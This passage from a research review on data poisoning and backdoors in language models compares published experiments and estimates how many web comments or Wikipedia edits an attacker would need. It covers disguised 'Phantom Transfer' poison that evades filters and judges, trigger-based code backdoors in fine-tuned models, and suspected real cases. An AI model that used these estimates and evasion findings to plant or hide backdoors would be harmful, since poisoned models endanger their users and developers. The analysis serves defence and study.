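The results conflict partly because they measure different things. Graf and colleagues' figures allow a comparison of the backdoor before and after SFT. Hu and colleagues' figures mainly show how strong the backdoor is at the end, since their models could hardly express it before SFT. A larger model could lose a greater share of its backdoor than a smaller one and still end up more dangerous. Suppose clean training lowers a large model's triggered score in the toy classifier from 12 to 5 and a small model's from 5 to 2.5. The large model keeps a smaller share of its score (42%, compared with 50%) but produces the payload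 more often (99% of the time, compared with 92%).

The absence of a trigger may explain much of the rest. A brand preference affects answers to ordinary questions, so training on clean chat data can weaken it. Few clean examples have much effect on a backdoor with a rare trigger. If larger models learn more from each example, they should pick up both the poison and the correction faster. A preference would then fade more in larger models, but a well-hidden backdoor would not. This explanation seems the most plausible, but nobody has tested it. Repeating Graf and colleagues' experiment with a trigger added to the same preference would test it.

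A second possibility is that Hu and colleagues partly measured ability. Their agents had to write a working command in response to a new request, which a very small model may fail to do even if it has learned the association. Comparing the probabilities of two finished sentences requires much less ability. Producing gibberish requires none, and Souly and colleagues found that the gibberish backdoor worked about equally well at every model size they tested.

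The variety of the poison texts may matter too. To make poison 0.1% of the data, Graf and colleagues apparently had to repeat each of their 40 texts roughly 1,300 times for the smallest model and 26,000 times for the largest. That much repetition might teach a large model the exact wording more than a general opinion, which would be of little use once SFT had changed the format. Hu and colleagues spread their poison over 10,000 topics and 50 styles. This difference could also explain why plain prose was Hu and colleagues' most effective format, while removing the chat labels made Graf and colleagues' poison less durable in large models.

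It is harder to tell whether the SFT recipe explains why the results differ. Developers usually lower the learning rate as models grow, so Graf and colleagues' use of one rate for all sizes may have disturbed the larger models more. But Hu and colleagues also used one rate for all sizes, half as high, and trained for five passes over the data rather than two. The difference in size range doesn't explain much by itself, because the ranges overlap between 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters and no result shows the trend reversing there.

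### How frontier training differs from the experiments

Even a reliable trend across model sizes would not be enough to predict what happens in frontier models, because their developers also train them differently from the models tested. Olmo 3 is again a useful guide to the differences.

Olmo 3's pretraining corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens is 59 times as large as Hu and colleagues' and 23 times as large as the corpus used for Souly and colleagues' biggest model. More clean text between poisoned documents leaves more time for forgetting. If an attacker scattered 250 documents evenly through 5.9 trillion tokens, they would be about 24 billion tokens apart. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the gap grew from about 50 million tokens in the smallest standard run to 1 billion in the largest, and the attack worked just as well. Increasing the gap again by a similar factor may therefore barely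 weaken the attack, at least when the backdoor makes the model output gibberish. But Souly and colleagues' separate test of forgetting covered at least about 3.6 billion tokens, so forgetting over 24 billion is mostly unexplored.

Midtraining should weaken backdoors more clearly. Olmo 3's midtraining lasts for 100 billion tokens, or about 48,000 of Pythia's training steps, and Souly and colleagues saw their backdoor fade over far fewer steps. Much of the midtraining data is code, which may weaken a backdoor in a coding agent more directly. The danger is that some poison passes the data selection, in which case it would make up a larger share of a smaller dataset and arrive later in training. Hu and colleagues left midtraining out of their pipeline and say it is unknown how poison would behave in that phase.

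Reinforcement learning is probably the largest difference in scale and the hardest to judge. Hu and colleagues used 200 single-turn tasks, each attempted about 160 times. Frontier agents are trained on much longer tasks, and for far longer. Extra training doesn't directly penalise a backdoor whose trigger never appears, but small indirect changes could add up. Pass@32 for the rare string had already fallen by between a quarter and a half after about 60 batches. For the ordinary string, Hu and colleagues used file paths containing the AI provider's own name, which might well appear in that provider's training environments. The model could then produce the command during training and receive less reward, though it might not be penalised if the task still succeeded. Longer reinforcement learning therefore seems more likely to weaken backdoors than to strengthen them, but this is little more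 than a guess.

Rewriting web pages into synthetic data can remove poison before training. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia, as some developers do to improve training text. The random characters in gibberish poison survived in 1.2% of documents, and text that repeated the user's prompt survived in 1.0%. With jailbreak poison, the harmful answer survived 70% of the time but the trigger only 6.7%, so most of these documents could no longer plant the backdoor. Claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents.

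Rewriting should therefore defend well against meaningless triggers but poorly against fluent claims. The rule-stating prose of Hu and colleagues falls between the two. A rewriter might keep a file path and a command because they look like technical facts, or it might change the address. Nobody has published a test of this. Rewriting also helps only if the developer discards the original page.

### What the researchers expect

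Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks become easier as models grow, because larger training sets give an attacker more places to put poison while the number of poisoned documents needed stays about the same. The evidence for this is good for planting simple backdoors in models of up to 13 billion parameters. They don't extend the conclusion to whether backdoors persist. They call earlier findings on that question inconclusive and think that continued clean training may eventually remove some backdoors.

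Hu and colleagues make the stronger prediction that frontier models will be "at least as" vulnerable as theirs, because attack success rose with size and showed no sign of levelling off. However, their largest model is less than seven times the size of their smallest, and they describe frontier models as orders of magnitude larger. Their prediction also doesn't account for differences in training. Their experiment left out midtraining and rewritten data, both of which would probably hinder the attacker. They acknowledge that they lacked the computing power to confirm the prediction, and they consider how persistence scales to be the most important open question.

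Anthropic, writing about its joint study with Souly and colleagues in 2025, put more weight on the attacker's difficulties. It said that attackers must design poison that resists both post-training and targeted defences, and that their main difficulty was getting text into the training data, not producing enough of it. Anthropic also thought poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must choose the poison first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model.

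These views come partly from the same people, since Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini worked on both projects. The later work weakens one of Anthropic's points, because a command backdoor survived SFT, DPO and RLVR almost intact even though the attackers didn't know the recipe. But the backdoor needed about 500,000 documents to survive reliably, so the difficulty of getting text into the training data matters more.

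## Evidence from real data pipelines and released models

In the pretraining experiments, researchers put poison directly into the training data. A real attacker has to publish it and hope that a developer's crawler collects it and no filter removes it. Graf and colleagues estimated how often this would work for comments posted on other people's web pages.

### The odds for a web comment

Their estimate is a product of three probabilities. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the text in open training datasets, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then replaced existing comments with planted ones in their own copies of the pages, and ran these through the software that extracts plain text for Olmo 3's training data. The planted comment survived 71.9% of the time. Of the pages where it survived, 5.5% also passed the filters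 that decide which pages are worth training on. The chance that a randomly chosen page would carry the poison into the training data is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%.

The filters discard most pages, but they don't check for poison. They test each page as a whole for properties such as length, repetition, language and general quality, so a short comment has little effect on the result. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds to get more of them past the filters, but the pass rate did not improve significantly.

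An attacker would have to go through about 186,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.00134) to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would have to post only about 6,300 comments.

However, the 250-document result from Souly and colleagues comes from a different kind of poison. Their documents averaged 1,680 tokens and contained gibberish, whereas the planted comments averaged 37.5 words of fluent English. If the amount of text matters more than the number of documents, an attacker using short comments would need about 8,600 of them in the corpus to match the amount of text in those 250 documents (at 1.3 tokens per word). Hu and colleagues needed about 500,000 documents to plant a reliable command backdoor. The table applies the same survival rates to all three targets.

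| Target | Poisoned documents in the corpus | Comments to post | Crawled pages to go through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, if the number of documents matters | 250 | 6,300 | 186,000 |
| Gibberish, if the amount of text matters | 8,600 | 218,000 | 6.4 million |
| Reliable command backdoor | 500,000 | 12.6 million | 372 million |

A spammer could plausibly post 6,300 comments, but posting 12.6 million would take a very large campaign that website owners would have many chances to notice. The figures in the first two rows may also be too low, because filters that check for English words and unusual symbols are more likely to remove gibberish than fluent English.

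Graf and colleagues simulated this to avoid harming real websites, so they don't know how many comments spam protection would block. Only about 23% of the pages with comments let visitors post without an account. An attacker who used only those pages would have to go through about 820,000 pages to place the same 6,300 comments. The filtering rates come from one open pipeline, and large AI companies may crawl and filter differently.

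Other ways of getting text onto someone else's page, such as advertising, can fail completely. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements, because the crawler saves the page before the advertisements load.

When a model rewrites the pages, it removes gibberish but keeps about two thirds of planted claims. It often changes their format, though. In Graf and colleagues' test, a claim kept its question-and-answer layout in only 34.3% of documents. Losing that layout could weaken the poison further, because the researchers' larger models hardly retained a brand preference without such a layout.

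### Wikipedia and expired web addresses

Wikipedia offers a more predictable route for poisoning. Carlini and colleagues could usually estimate to within about half an hour when the next public snapshot would copy a given article. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but about 32% of the edits they reversed had stayed up for more than an hour. Carlini and colleagues used these timings to estimate that 6.5% of malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would end up in the snapshot. Of the 35 other languages they analyzed, 22 were easier to poison than English, with success rates as high as 25.3%.

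At 6.5%, an attacker would need about 3,850 well-timed edits to get 250 poisoned articles into a snapshot. That is fewer than the number of web comments required, but Wikipedia can ban accounts and limit how fast they edit. Carlini and colleagues did not account for these defenses, or for a developer's filtering after the snapshot. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's source data, but that small share matters much less if an attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their proportion.

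For image datasets that are lists of web addresses, the remedy is to publish a cryptographic hash of every file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Six datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers. But in one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online and only 1.1 million matched the original file, so a strict check would discard most of the images still available. Many images change for innocent reasons, such as a website resizing them. Hashes also don't protect against poison that was already on a page when the maintainers first collected it.

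### Poison that passes inspection

Filtering out suspicious text works only if the poison looks suspicious. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested disguised poison against eleven defences that screen or rewrite the training data.

Researchers told a model to admire a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and had it write short answers to 52,000 ordinary prompts. They then used about 100 search patterns and a second model as judge to remove every answer that mentioned or hinted at the target. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching brevity. In one example, the answer to a request to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit is "59°". Models trained on this dataset still began to name the target when asked for their favourite country or president. This happened even when the trained model and the model that wrote the answers came from different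 companies.

The table shows how often they named the exact target after three treatments of the data. The first removed 10% of examples at random, as a control. In the second, a judge model that was told the target and the method removed whatever it flagged as suspicious. In the third, another model paraphrased every answer.

| Target | Trained model | Random removal | Informed judge | Paraphrasing |
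|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | GPT-4.1 | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan | GPT-4.1 | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | GPT-4.1 | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | GPT-4.1 | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| Catholicism | GPT-4.1 mini | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Reagan | GPT-4.1 mini | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | GPT-4.1 mini | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | GPT-4.1 mini | 36% | 32% | 52% |

The informed judge removed no more than 5.8% of the poisoned examples and made little difference. Draganov and colleagues also describe the effect of paraphrasing as marginal, but on average it cut the rate by about a third in GPT-4.1 and by nearly half in the smaller model. Each figure comes from about 50 questions, so the apparent rise for the United Kingdom may be chance. The researchers don't know what carries the preference. In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, they write that they can't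 identify the poison in the data even when they know the target.

The same method can plant a backdoor. Draganov and colleagues had one model rephrase prompts as an admirer of Reagan and then answer them as an admirer of Catholicism, and they removed overt references to both. Models trained on the result favoured Catholicism more when a question mentioned Reagan, and the informed judge and paraphrasing again failed to prevent this. But the method is unreliable, because it worked much worse when the two topics were swapped.

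To carry out this attack, someone would have to supply much of a fine-tuning dataset, for example by publishing one that a developer adopts or by tampering with a model that writes training data. Leaving comments on web pages wouldn't be enough, because the attack's success depends on the share of poisoned examples. Draganov and colleagues poisoned all the training examples in their main experiments and half in their backdoor experiment. They tested the models straight after this fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether the preference or the backdoor would survive further training.

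Conventional poison is much easier to catch. Simpler versions of the same filters detected every poisoned example in a published backdoor dataset with a fixed trigger word.

### Altering a model after its release

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer who also works for the code-security company Semgrep, altered a model that anyone can download. According to Digital Trends, ten poisoned training examples were enough to make it reliably write code that would let an attacker run commands on the user's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. She found larger models easier to poison. In a harmless first test, she had gotten a model to change how it formats names in JavaScript, even when told not to.

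The ten examples can't be compared with the 250 documents as a measure of the threat to frontier models, because Paxton-Fear chose all the fine-tuning data. No developer trained the model on clean data afterwards, so the demonstration doesn't test persistence. Digital Trends also gives no success rate. It describes no trigger either, so the flaw may have appeared in all the code the model wrote, which would make it easier to discover than a backdoor.

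AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a similar demonstration that did use a trigger. A researcher at AISLE, a security company, trained a small add-on for each of five open models. The altered models inserted the payload every time they were asked to change a file in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), but behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried. This trigger is rare among users overall but routine for kernel developers, much as a file path containing one company's name would be routine for that company's developers.

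Paxton-Fear's colleagues Isaac Evans and Cris Thomas argue that people can hardly predict how a model will behave even when its weights are public, according to the French news report *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*. That is a fair concern for someone who downloads a model from a stranger. But flyingpenguin's blog reply, *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, points out that a hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new hash, so people who use the original release and check its hash are unaffected.

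Poisoning a developer's corpus gets around this protection. The official release would already contain the backdoor, so checking the hash would only confirm that the poisoned model had arrived intact. The backdoor would reach every customer, including those who can use the model only through the company's servers. But the attacker gives up control over the rest of the training and can't test the finished backdoor before release.

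Criminals also have simpler ways to attack people through downloaded models. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a count by the security company JFrog, which found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. This code is ordinary malware packaged with a model, not behaviour the model has learned. The count shows that people upload hostile models, but it doesn't measure how many models contain backdoors.

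### Suspected attacks

Carlini and colleagues made one of the few systematic searches for real poisoning, though in image datasets. They looked for web addresses that had changed owner and now served different images. In one dataset, they found one match among the addresses hosting more than ten images, and its new owner was a speculator who showed advertisements. They found none in a second dataset of about 400 million images, but they inspected by hand only a few thousand of the millions of addresses that hosted at least one changed image.

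One suspected case involved Alibaba's large commercial model Qwen 2.5-Max. A jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have made it recite obscene lyrics using a phrase he had seeded online, which some observers attributed to poisoned training data. The Stack reported a different explanation from Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, who said the attack exploited the search tool that the model uses to find up-to-date information. If so, the planted text reached the model while it was answering and need not have been in its training data. Repeating the prompt with search switched off would help distinguish the two explanations, since a backdoor in the weights should still work.

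The same ambiguity affects a much larger campaign by the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. ExecutiveGov, a news site about US government contracting, cites research describing the network's coordinated attempt to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda. Follow-up research found popular chatbots citing the network's websites. A citation suggests that a chatbot found the page through search, although the same text could also be in its training data. Even if it is, this propaganda is closer to belief manipulation than to a backdoor, because it has no trigger. The campaign still shows that someone is willing to publish text on a large scale to influence models.

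### What a lack of confirmed cases can show

None of these cases is a confirmed backdoor in a deployed frontier model, and it isn't publicly known whether any such model has one planted by an outsider. The lack of confirmed cases is some evidence that such backdoors are uncommon, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely a backdoor is to be discovered.

Suppose each working backdoor has a 5% chance of becoming public by now. The chance that none had become public would be 0.95^20, or 36%, if 20 existed, and 0.6% if 100 existed. The absence of public cases would then be strong evidence against there being 100 backdoors but very weak evidence against there being one or two.

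The 5% is only an illustration, and the true figure must vary enormously with the payload. Users who received gibberish would probably post about it. A command that runs only inside one company might never be discovered, and a victim who did find it might blame a web page the agent had just read, because malicious instructions on a page can cause the same behaviour. A backdoor whose owner has never used the trigger would have no victims. Any harm from text posted today would also be delayed until a developer had collected it, trained a model on it and released that model.

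The released Gaperon models contain a backdoor from pretraining, but people know about it only because the developers planted it and said so.

### What developers and governments check

According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), Microsoft is also expanding its Secure Development Lifecycle, the security practices its software teams follow, to cover data poisoning and other threats to AI systems. This commitment is less informative than a test result for a particular model. Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files, so customers can't run it on a closed frontier model and must rely on whatever checks the developer makes.

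Draganov and colleagues found that audits of finished models also have weaknesses. When they asked models directly about their preferences, a GPT-5 judge flagged every evaluation of a model with a constant bias towards Reagan as suspicious, but also flagged 30% of evaluations of a clean model. This audit did substantially worse on models whose bias appeared only with the trigger. Petri, an automated tool that holds long conversations with a model to look for bad behaviour, gave poisoned and clean models similar scores.

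Government guidance focuses on the data. ExecutiveGov reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners issued advice in 2025 that includes checking data quality and verifying the source of data as it is collected. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for secure and robust AI systems in national security and promotes sharing information between agencies about AI threats. These measures matter particularly to the US military, which is already adopting commercial language models.

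Checking where data comes from would help against a fraudulent dataset or an expired web address that has a new owner. It would help much less against a comment on a genuine page, because the page does come from the site it claims to. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments or filter them separately, and compare copies of a page from different dates to find text that visitors have added. They did not test either measure. Removing comments would discard useful discussion, and it wouldn't stop an attacker who publishes their own pages.
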